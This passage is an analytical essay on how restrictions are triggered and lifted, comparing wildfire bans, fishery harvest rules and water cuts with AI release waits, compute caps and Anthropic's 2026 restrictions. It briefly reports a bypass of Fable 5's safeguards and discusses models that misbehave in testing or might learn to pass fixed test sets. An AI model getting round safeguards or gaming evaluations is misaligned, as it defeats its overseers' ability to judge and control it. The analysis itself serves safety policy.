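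Stage I mainly restricts campers and smokers. People may still light fires in campground fire pits, like those that stayed open in the Sawtooth forest, or in a similar permanent structure on their own land. They may smoke in a vehicle or building, at a recreation site, or on a patch of bare ground at least three feet across. Stage II adds the limits on campground fires and vehicles described earlier. It also forbids chainsaws, welding and blasting from early afternoon until after midnight, when the vegetation is most likely to ignite. Workers must stay for an hour after they finish to watch for smoke.

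Both stages exempt cooking on gas in a cleared area, firefighters and officers on duty, and anyone with a written permit for the activity. The US Forest Service's 2003 guide for Arizona and New Mexico bases such exemptions on the principle that agencies should first restrict the people they control least. A ban therefore usually reaches the public long before it reaches contractors, who already work under conditions the agency can enforce. The guide gives the example of a landowner who needs to weld a broken water pipe during Stage II. The permit must specify who may do the work, where and when they may do it, and which roads they may use, and the official should record the reasons for granting or refusing it.

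That guide adds two more steps, closing part of the forest and then all of it. It provides order templates that lawyers have already approved, so a forest supervisor can impose a standard restriction without waiting for the legal review that an unusual order needs. Preparing the response in advance saves time when managers have the least of it and discourages them from improvising.

### Slopes in fisheries

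The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on fish stocks, uses the proportional rule described earlier. In symbols,

F = F<sub>MSY</sub> × min(1, B / B<sub>trigger</sub>)

F is the fishing mortality rate, which measures how hard boats fish. F<sub>MSY</sub> is the rate expected to give the largest catch the stock can sustain. B is the estimated weight of spawning fish, and B<sub>trigger</sub> is the trigger level. The "min" keeps the rate from rising above F<sub>MSY</sub> when fish are plentiful.

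Suppose F<sub>MSY</sub> is 0.3, the trigger level is 150,000 tonnes and scientists estimate the stock at 120,000 tonnes. The stock is at 80% of the trigger level, so the permitted rate is 80% of F<sub>MSY</sub>, or 0.24. Ignoring natural deaths, fishing at a rate of F removes a share 1 − e<sup>−F</sup> of the stock in a year. Boats could therefore take about 21% of the stock, or 25,600 tonnes. At the trigger level they could take 26%, or 38,900 tonnes, so a 20% smaller stock means a 34% smaller catch.

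The ICES slope reaches zero only when there are no fish left, although ICES can advise a complete closure for a stock so small that its ability to reproduce is in doubt. Many other fisheries use a ramp that reaches zero sooner. In one common version, boats may not fish at all when the stock is at or below 10% of its unfished size, and may fish at the full rate from 40% upward. Between those points,

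permitted share of the full rate = (stock − 10%) / (40% − 10%)

A reading of 25% is halfway up the ramp and permits half the full rate. The stock is then 62.5% of its size at the top of the ramp, so half the rate gives about 31% of the full catch. The managers of groundfish on the US West Coast use the same two triggers but apply the ramp to the catch in tonnes, so a reading of 25% there permits half the full catch. A fishery that switched from one version to the other could change its quota by more than a third without altering either trigger.

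The table compares the two slopes with a step that closes the fishery below 20%. For the comparison, the proportional rule's trigger level is also 40% of the unfished stock.

| Stock, as a share of its unfished size | Proportional rule | Ramp from 10% to 40% | Step at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% of full rate | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 75% | 67% | 100% |
| 25% | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| 21% | 53% | 37% | 100% |
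| 19% | 48% | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Surveys can't reliably distinguish a stock at 21% from one at 19%. Under the step, that difference decides whether anyone fishes, while under either slope it changes the permitted rate by a few points. An error in the reading does limited damage anywhere on a slope, whereas under the step it makes no difference unless the reading is near 20%.

Slopes suit an activity that can be measured in quantities and is carried out by a fairly small number of people who can be monitored. A fleet can land 25,600 tonnes of fish instead of 38,900, and inspectors can weigh the catch. A campfire is either lit or not, and although a land agency could in theory ration campfire permits by ERC, thousands of visitors would have to look up the day's allowance and rangers would have to check it. Steps are easier to remember and enforce, and they are also better when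 a safeguard works only as a complete package.

Most AI safeguards work only as a complete set. If a company secures 60% of the routes by which a thief could copy a model's weights, the thief can use the others, so it makes sense for a capability threshold to switch on the full set. Computing power can be adjusted by degrees, so the compute minimums that Lifland and colleagues propose could rise with the pace of capability gains, for example by adding one percentage point to the customers' share for every extra index point of capability gained in a year. Auditors with access to the companies would have to do the job that dock inspectors do in fisheries.

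### Combining several indicators

Managers using six criteria also need to decide how many must be met. The US Forest Service's 2003 guide lists five: the ERC, the safety of firefighters and the public, current fires and available crews, social and economic effects, and the number of visitors. Only the ERC is a numerical index, and the guide lets the official decide how to weigh the criteria. A rule that left less to the official could require that any one criterion, a majority or all of them be met, or it could combine them in a weighted score.

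Consider an imaginary fire district that measures six things on the same day.

| Indicator | Reading | Level that counts as dangerous | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture in large logs | 11% | 12% or less | Yes |
| Three-day mean ERC | 93rd percentile | 90th or above | Yes |
| Fires started by people this month | 9 | 8 or more | Yes |
| Danger class | High | Very high or above | No |
| Fire crews free | 6 of 10 | Fewer than 4 | No |
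| Next rain forecast | In 4 days | None for a week | No |

Three of the six criteria are met, so the district restricts campfires if its rule requires only one, but not if it requires a majority of four or all six. If the district instead gives 25 points each to log moisture and the ERC, gives 12.5 to each of the others, and restricts campfires at 60, the score is 62.5 and campfires are banned. With equal weights, the score would be 50 and there would be no ban. Two of these five methods produce a ban for the same forest on the same day, so the choice of method matters as much as any of the levels in the table.

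The weights in this example are also flawed because they partly count dryness twice. The ERC calculation already includes the moisture in large logs, so the district has given half its points to two overlapping measures of dryness. Giving every criterion one vote would reduce the double-counting but not eliminate it.

To see how much this matters, suppose each of the six indicators signals danger on 10% of safe days and 80% of dangerous days, and errs independently of the others.

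| Restrict when | False alarms on safe days | Dangerous days caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is met | 47% | More than 99.9% |
| At least four are met | 0.1% | 90% |
| All six are met | One day in a million | 26% |

The majority rule does so well here because we assumed the indicators are independent. If all six always rose and fell together, every method would give 10% false alarms and catch 80% of dangerous days, just as a single indicator would. Real indicators are partly correlated, so adding another measure of dryness improves the rule much less than adding a measure of something unrelated to dryness.

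Majority votes and weighted scores make sense only when all the indicators are evidence about the same danger. They could combine several imperfect tests for a single danger, such as cyberattacks. But AI companies track separate dangers. A weighted score could let a model's poor performance on hacking tests offset its strong performance on questions about pathogens, even though a model that can't hack is no less useful to someone making a biological weapon. The companies are therefore right to require safeguards when a model crosses any one threshold. Legislators use the "all" method to exempt small firms. SB 53, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds.

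### Testing a rule on simulated futures

Nobody can work out on paper how a rule will perform over decades when the readings are wrong and the restriction itself changes the next reading. Fisheries scientists therefore test rules by simulation before adopting them. They begin with an operating model, a computer program that simulates how many fish are born, grow and die. The scientists know the true number of simulated fish, but the rule must set a quota using only simulated survey data with realistic errors, which a second part of the program produces. The simulated boats then catch the quota (or somewhat more, if the scientists want to allow for cheating), and the operating model calculates how many fish are left for the following year.

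Suppose the true stock is 25% of its unfished size but the simulated survey is a fifth too high and gives 30%. The ramp then permits 67% of the full rate instead of 50%. The operating model removes the extra fish, and the next survey measures a smaller stock, perhaps with an error in the other direction. The scientists repeat this for several simulated decades, then rerun the simulation hundreds of times with different random errors.

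They also change the operating model. In one version the fish breed slowly, in another the sea warms, and in a third the historical catch records are wrong. Finally, they compare the candidate rules on performance measures the managers chose beforehand, typically the average catch, how much the quota changes from year to year, and how often the stock falls below a dangerous level. No rule does best on all three, so managers still have to choose, but they can see what they would give up with each rule.

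The International Whaling Commission helped pioneer this method after an earlier rule failed. In the mid-1970s it adopted a procedure that banned hunting any whale stock below 54% of its original size and allowed catches of up to 90% of the maximum sustainable yield from stocks above that level. The procedure looked cautious, but it required estimates of the sustainable yield that scientists couldn't make with the data they had, so they argued about the estimates every year. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling.

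Over the following years its scientists ran five competing procedures through 100-year simulations. In some trials the records included only half of the whales actually killed. In others the surveys consistently overcounted the whales, or an epidemic killed half the stock. The procedure they chose, designed by Justin Cooke, uses only the history of catches and the survey counts with their margins of error. It kept the 54% cutoff but changed how the rule handles uncertainty. It works out the range of catch limits that fit the data and picks one slightly below the middle, at about the 41st percentile. The scientists adjusted that percentile until, in a trial with slow-breeding whales, the typical stock ended the century at 72% of its original size.

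The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch, because its members could not agree on inspection and the moratorium remains in force. Norway, which hunts minke whales under a formal objection, has used a version adjusted to leave about 60%. People still have to decide how many whales there should be, even though simulation can show how each setting would affect the population.

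The southern bluefin tuna fishery has used a tested rule to set its quotas. By 2011 scientists estimated that the spawning stock had fallen to about 5% of its unfished size. The international commission that manages the fishery adopted the rule that year, after its scientists had adjusted it in simulations to give a 70% chance of reaching 20% by 2035. The rule resets the quota every three years and can move it by no more than 3,000 tonnes at a time, which limits the harm that one unusual survey can do to the fleet or the stock. The quota rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647 tonnes in 2018. By 2020 scientists estimated that the stock was at about 20%, the target for 2035.

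The improvement was not due to the rule alone. The commission had already cut the quota by 20% in 2009, and boats were reporting their catches more honestly than before. The commission had to shelve an earlier simulation-tested rule in 2006 after investigators found that large catches had gone unreported for years, which meant that the operating models relied on false records. Simulation testing protects a fishery only against the errors that the testers include. The 2011 rule later lost one of its indicators when an aerial survey of young tuna ended. In 2019 the commission adopted a newly tested replacement that uses genetic tagging and aims for a 50% chance of reaching 30% by 2035.

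### What waiting periods would do to AI progress

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long each advance may be delayed. Taking extra safety compute from customers, and using most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic version of the model and from 25% to 14% in an optimistic one. Cutting capability research as well lowers that chance by less than one further percentage point.

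The 75%, the 25% and the amount of safety gained per unit of compute are all starting assumptions, but the recommendation barely changes between 75% and 25%. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. This exception is serious because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.

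Amodei, who hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. Two analyses from early December 2026 estimated the effect of this wait. One of them, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), uses the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. It estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait, and 37 days later with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

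Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives separate figures for two milestones.

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. They agree well with the 126 and 37 days, but both analyses rely on AI Futures modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

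It may seem odd that a 60-day wait could cause a delay of 126 days. A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures model shows how. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model that researchers are using, and that capability doubles every 90 days when they get each new model immediately. If they must always use a model that is L days old, the growth rate r is the solution of

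r = k · e<sup>−rL</sup>, where k = ln 2 / 90

With a 60-day wait, capability doubles every 125 days instead of every 90. With a 14-day wait, it doubles about every 99 days. Over three doublings, the 60-day wait adds about 106 days of delay and the 14-day wait adds about 28. Researchers with an older model make less progress, so the next model is also weaker, and the loss accumulates for as long as the wait applies. A longer wait adds slightly less delay per day of waiting, as in the results of Gould and Bostock.

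Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment nearly too inadequate for words and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but the modelled delay is less than half that because work continues during each wait. Häggström's complaint is therefore stronger than the 84-day total suggests, at least if the purpose is delay. The wait also gives evaluators time to find problems before a model begins to shape its successor, which none of these figures measures.

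Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training run of its next model by six weeks has far less effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The company is postponing only one run, and its other research continues in the meantime and can improve that run when it starts. A 14-day wait is shorter but applies to every new frontier model. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which postponed the run to improve security and alignment. A model of capabilities can't be used to judge whether six weeks was enough for that.

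A limit on computing power seems to cause a longer delay than any of these waits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustration, an uncapped company spends 64% of its compute on this research. They still expect a year to be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect over the long term.

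All these estimates depend on how widely the restriction applies. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and describes this assumption as generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Under that proposal, a company could deploy a series of modest upgrades immediately, and the real delay would be shorter than the modelled one.

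*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design meant to close this gap. The developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, and staff may use that version only for safety testing during a waiting period, set at 10 days at first and possibly rising to 90. The whole model family comes under the rule as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small upgrades count once they add up. An auditor can release one named version early to deal with an emergency, much as Idaho exempts firefighters from its bans. Training may continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

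The estimates also assume that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase.

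One assumption about research judgment can change such forecasts substantially. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to separate two skills: choosing small experiments whose results carry over to large models, and recognizing whether a better score reflects anything of real value. The second skill is harder to train because nobody can score it quickly. If AI improves at both skills equally fast, the adapted model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill one-sixth as fast as at the first, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month shift is about five times the modelled effect of a 60-day wait.

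The estimated delays aren't necessarily wrong by the same amount, because each compares two model runs that share the same assumptions. But a fisheries scientist would treat the two versions as separate operating models and look for a restriction that performs acceptably in both. They would also add errors to the readings. If the readings were as uncertain as METR's time horizons, a wait would start too early in some simulated futures and too late in others. The published delays are for waits that start on schedule, so they are best read as estimates of what a 60-day or 14-day wait could achieve if the trigger worked perfectly.

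## When to tighten and when to relax

Fire, drought and fishery restrictions usually end when the indicator recovers, whereas a 14-day wait ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned in the meantime. Whoever writes a recovery-based rule has to decide how far the indicator must recover and how long it must stay there. The simplest choice is to lift a restriction at the same level that started it, but this works badly when readings hover near that level.

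Suppose a fire district measures its danger index on nine consecutive days. One possible rule bans campfires whenever the index is 90 or above. Another starts the ban when the index is 90 or above and ends it only after three readings in a row of 75 or below.

| Day | Reading | Single level of 90 | Entry at 90, exit after three readings at or below 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | No ban | No ban |
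| 2 | 91 | Ban starts | Ban starts |
| 3 | 89 | Ban ends | Ban |
| 4 | 92 | Ban starts | Ban |
| 5 | 87 | Ban ends | Ban |
| 6 | 91 | Ban starts | Ban |
| 7 | 74 | Ban ends | Ban |
| 8 | 73 | No ban | Ban |
| 9 | 72 | No ban | Ban ends |

The single level switches the ban on or off six times, so campers would have to check the rules every morning. The other rule switches it twice. It combines hysteresis, which means setting the exit level safer than the entry level, with a persistence rule, which requires three readings in a row. The ban is in force for seven days instead of three, but on two of the four extra days the index stood at 89 and 87, when the forest was hardly safer than at 90.

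In this series, either a lower exit level or a persistence rule would have cut the number of switches to two on its own, but they protect against different problems. If the readings were 91, 74 and 91, perhaps because of a brief shower or a faulty sensor, a lower exit level alone would lift the ban and then immediately reimpose it. A persistence rule with a single level of 90 would do the same if the readings were 91, 89, 88, 87 and 91.

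### Exit rules for fires, droughts and fish

The National Interagency Fire Center's flow chart for lifting fire restrictions in western Colorado uses both devices. The ERC must stay at 75% or less for three days, and managers generally wait until fuels and weather "have moderated greatly".

If the 75% is a percentile, a district that paired this exit with Idaho's entry at the 90th percentile would spend an average of 18 days of a 120-day season between the two thresholds. On those days, two neighboring districts with identical readings could have opposite rules because one had been drier the week before. Any rule with hysteresis can produce this result, which may look arbitrary to a camper.

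The required 30-day outlook is the weakest of the four conditions, since forecasters can't predict the weather on particular days that far ahead. If the other three conditions hold, managers may consider lifting a ban even when the outlook is unfavorable.

Drought planners can also make leaving a stage slower than entering it. In *Developing multiple indicators and triggers for drought plans* (2006), Steinemann and Cavalcanti give triggers for Georgia that use one persistence rule for entering a drought stage and a different one for leaving it. They also point out that planners have often picked triggers arbitrarily, from indicators that are hard to compare with each other.

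Suppose a plan requires two dry months to enter a stage and four normal months to leave it. Two dry months are followed by two normal, two dry and then four normal. The restriction starts after the second month and ends after the tenth. If two normal months were enough to leave, it would start and end twice, and households would face limits for four months instead of eight. The longer restriction makes sense if the supplier relies on an aquifer, because two normal months can turn lawns green while the groundwater stays low. It makes less sense for a small reservoir that one storm can fill.

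Georgia's regulations have since left more to officials' judgment. As of September 2024, the Georgia Department of Natural Resources' *Drought Indicators and Triggers* required an official to monitor conditions "as needed", using indicators that "may include" rainfall, streamflow, groundwater and reservoir levels. A persistence rule does little to constrain an official who can choose which readings count.

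Fisheries managers use some of the widest gaps between the level that triggers a restriction and the level that lifts it. On the US West Coast they declare most groundfish stocks overfished below 25% of their unfished size, then limit catches under a rebuilding plan until the stock is back at 40%. A stock growing by 5% a year would need almost ten years to get there. The rebuilding plan for blue king crab around Alaska's Pribilof Islands is stricter and keeps the fishery closed until the stock has fully rebuilt. Boats last fished for it in the 1998–99 season, and 25 years later the crab had not recovered, so fishing was evidently not the only thing keeping the stock small. A strict exit level may make a restriction permanent if the restriction can't change the indicator used to decide when to lift it.

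### How much delay a rule can afford

Someone has to take a reading, decide what it means and put the restriction into effect, and the hazard can grow during all three steps. If it doubles every d days and the steps take D days in total, it will have grown by a factor of 2<sup>D/d</sup> before the restriction starts. The entry level therefore has to be

entry level = highest tolerable level / 2<sup>D/d</sup>

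A week's delay is harmless for a campfire ban based on the moisture in large logs, because that moisture moves only about 15% of the way toward balance with the air in a week. Fisheries managers can tolerate a delay of a year or two for a long-lived species, because its numbers change slowly.

Cyberattacks can grow much faster, as Japan's breach reports did in October 2026. Britain's NCSC took about two months to recognize that autumn's rise. If authorities took that long to respond while attacks doubled every month, the number would quadruple before they acted. An official who wanted to keep reports from exceeding 600 a month would have to impose the restriction at 150. Japan had more than 150 reports in every month from April onward, so the restriction would have been in force permanently.

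Most of this delay comes from measurement. Restricting a model that runs on its developer's computers takes hours, and OpenAI's rule for security alerts allows 30 minutes for a decision. An official could shorten the delay more by requiring companies to report breaches within days than by speeding up the decision that follows.

### The Colorado River's forecasts

Another way to make up for delay is to act on a forecast. The Colorado River supplies seven US states and Mexico, and since 2007 the federal government has tied cuts in the lower basin to the water level in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the dam, forecasts the lake's level on January 1, and that forecast determines the following year's cuts. The table gives the cuts in acre-feet, including contributions that the states added in 2019. An acre-foot of water covers an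 acre one foot deep.

| Forecast level on January 1 | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 feet | 192,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 512,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 feet | 592,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 feet | 640,000 | 27,000 | 200,000 to 350,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 720,000 | 30,000 | 350,000 |

In August 2021 the Bureau forecast a level of about 1,066 feet and declared the first official shortage. Arizona lost 18% of its allotment for 2022, and most of the cut fell on farmers in the center of the state. The forecast gave them more than four months to decide which fields to leave unplanted, while a rule based on the level measured on January 1 would have given them no notice.

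Forecasts can put Lake Mead in the wrong tier. If the Bureau forecasts 1,052 feet and its errors have a standard deviation of 4 feet, there is a 31% chance the lake will end up below 1,050. Arizona and Nevada would then take 84,000 acre-feet more than the rule intended, which lowers the lake by roughly a foot. This is a small error, and the next August forecast can correct it. Forecasts that assumed the wetter conditions of earlier decades would do more damage, because they would be too high year after year.

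The size of the cuts turned out to be a bigger problem than the forecasts, because precise triggers are of limited use when the response is too weak. In June 2022 the Bureau's commissioner told the Senate that the basin needed to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in the following year, but even the lowest tier cut the three states' supply by only 1.1 million.

The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026, and the states could not agree on a replacement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations*, the government will instead use a ten-year framework of key thresholds and ranges, with operating guidelines that cover only two years at a time. The Secretary of the Interior signed the first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, in August (Interior Department, 2026). The maximum cut for the lower basin states is now 3 million acre-feet, according to Holland & Hart's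 *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines*. That is 40% of their combined allotment. The government did not adopt further reductions of about 600,000 acre-feet that its environmental study had attributed to Mexico.

The new arrangement lets officials correct a bad setting within two years, but it gives water users less certainty. A farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard knows the range of possible cuts through 2036 but the actual rules only through 2028. For AI this tradeoff might be worthwhile, since a hacking test like Cybench can become too easy within 18 months, and a rule that fixed its tests for ten years would then be useless for most of that time.

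### Restrictions that work only before release

Unlike the Bureau, which can revise its decision next August, a developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights. Waiting for more information before publishing is therefore worthwhile, even if the model is probably safe.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm a month, testers would discover this within three months, and people would use the model for two years. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the expected harm is 5% of $240 million, or $12 million. If it first offers the model only through its own service, it can withdraw the model after three months if testers find it dangerous, which reduces the expected harm to $1.5 million. Waiting is worthwhile unless three months of open access is worth at least $10.5 million more than three months of access through the service. In practice, testers would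 not find every danger in three months, so the benefit of waiting would be smaller.

OpenAI tried a related approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders could study each version before OpenAI irreversibly released the next. But a small model's harmless record is weak evidence that a larger one with new abilities will also be harmless.

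Even a model that stays on the company's computers has some irreversible effects. A developer can close an attacker's account but can't take back an exploit the model has already written. If a model with hidden flaws helps train its successor, those flaws may be hard to trace or remove. That is an argument for a waiting period inside the company, before any customer sees the model.

### What can justify relaxing an AI restriction

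A finished AI model doesn't become less capable, so there are only a few good reasons to relax a restriction on it: its safeguards have improved, the systems it could be used against have better defenses, or the first measurement was too high. In 2026, restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models eased for at least two of these reasons.

In April, Anthropic gave the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Wider access would depend on sufficient safeguards. On June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with protections that send risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.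 Anthropic described Fable 5 with these protections as safe for general use.

The evidence for this was internal evaluations, attempts by Anthropic's own staff to break the safeguards, and adversarial tests by outsiders. Anthropic had named the condition in advance but had not set a score that would satisfy it. It also relaxed the restriction only for the version with safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that in November the less protected version was still available only to vetted organizations, though more organizations could apply.

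Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

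Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two kinds of evidence for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

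These two findings support different conclusions. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing, the first reading was too high, and Fable 5 could have returned unchanged. The new classifier matters only if the bypass was dangerous. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against the next one. Most of the evidence comes from a company that wanted to resume selling its product.

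The comparison with other models has a further weakness as a basis for lifting restrictions. An ability that only one model has in June may be common by December, so the restricted model will look less exceptional even as attackers become better equipped. The same problem affects a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. Its four criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass enables, how much effort it needs, how easily someone could find it and how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The scale could give governments a shared indicator, which they lacked in June, but the last criterion means that a bypass's score could fall simply because other companies had released comparable models.

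Nobody had published the measured risk level that would end the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These are promises about future conduct, and it remains unclear how much commercial pressure affected the decision. Italy's data protection authority was more open about its 2023 restriction on ChatGPT. It published a list of required changes, mostly about privacy and users' ages, and restored access that April after OpenAI had made enough of them. OpenAI therefore knew what it had to do, although privacy notices are much easier to check than a model's resistance to attack.

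OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a milder version of this process in June, when the company limited it to government-approved customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the limit temporary and expected broader availability within weeks. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The 30-day limit protects companies from an indefinite review, but it ends the review whether or not the government has finished testing.

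No AI restriction has yet been lifted solely because outside defenses improved, although the limited release of Mythos was partly meant to improve them. Organizations with early access could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. The restriction worked more like a fishing quota than a campfire ban, because the delay itself could reduce the danger. Anthropic could have tied wider release to the number of critical flaws defenders had fixed, but it chose a condition about its own safeguards.

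Anthropic can also relax those safeguards by small amounts. It deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and expected to reduce these false positives as testing continued. The new classifier in June temporarily increased them by flagging more ordinary coding work. Anthropic adjusted the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Small adjustments let a developer see the effect of one change before making a larger one.

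### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described several restrictions that Anthropic had placed on itself. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because, he said, its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

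In a separate decision, Anthropic postponed a future model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Some news reports described the six-week delay as a delay to a release, but the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* refers to pretraining. The last restriction is the 14-day wait, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

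| Restriction | What ends it | Measurable exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release | Misuse classifiers meet Anthropic's standard | In principle, but Anthropic gave no number |
| Limited internal use of one model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No |
| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks, then satisfactory progress | Only the minimum length |
| Wait before use in AI research | 14 days pass | Yes, but it measures time rather than risk |

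The pause on general release comes closest to a proper trigger rule. It depends on how often Anthropic's classifiers miss a dangerous request, which Anthropic can measure and which can improve. But an outsider can't tell how far the classifiers are from the standard, or whether the standard will change before the pause ends.

The pretraining delay is harder to assess. Anthropic could extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, which is better than letting it expire automatically. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These numbers measure effort, and a company could move 100 people without making its weights any harder to steal. Amodei also stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. That speaks well of Anthropic's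 caution, but it means there was no public measurement of risk at the start to compare with a later one.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining might have planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. There is no public evidence that this happened. The suspicion would have been easier to test if the reading that triggered the delay and the level at which it would end had been published.

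The 14-day wait has the clearest end, and the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check the dates. Its start is less clear because someone must decide which models advance the frontier. As quoted by Lifland, Amodei's proposed legal version would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially, but it doesn't specify what measurement would justify an extension.

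Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether restrictions should depend on measured safety. Amodei prefers blocking training and deployment until a company has matching safeguards, because this gives a company that wants to resume a reason to build them, whereas a fixed wait does not. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power for AI research and doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested decisions. Amodei is right about the incentive, but the rule will reward real safety only if the tests are hard to pass by luck.

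A persistence rule, which requires several clean test rounds in a row before a restriction is relaxed, would make it harder for a company to pass by repeating the test until it gets lucky. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and the company may release it after one round of 50 runs without a failure. The model has about an 8% chance of passing any one round. If the company makes trivial changes and tests again, the chance of at least one clean round in ten is 55%. If the rule requires three clean rounds in a row, the chance of passing within ten rounds falls to about 1 in 300. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so the tests would also have to change between rounds. Otherwise a model that had learned to handle the same 50 situations could pass every time.

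## False alarms, missed alarms and whether restrictions reduce harm

Stricter tests also hold back models that are safe. A model that misbehaves in only 0.5% of runs has a 78% chance of getting through 50 runs without a failure, but a 47% chance of doing so three times in a row. A company that required three clean sets of runs would therefore delay this good model more than half the time (a false alarm) to avoid releasing a bad one (a missed alarm). Whether the stricter test is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does and on how much harm the restriction prevents.

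### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice for about a century. Let p be the chance of harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of restricting, and e the share of the loss that the restriction prevents. Without a restriction, the expected loss is pL. With one, people pay C for certain and still face a chance p of losing the remaining (1 − e)L. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

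C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (e · L)

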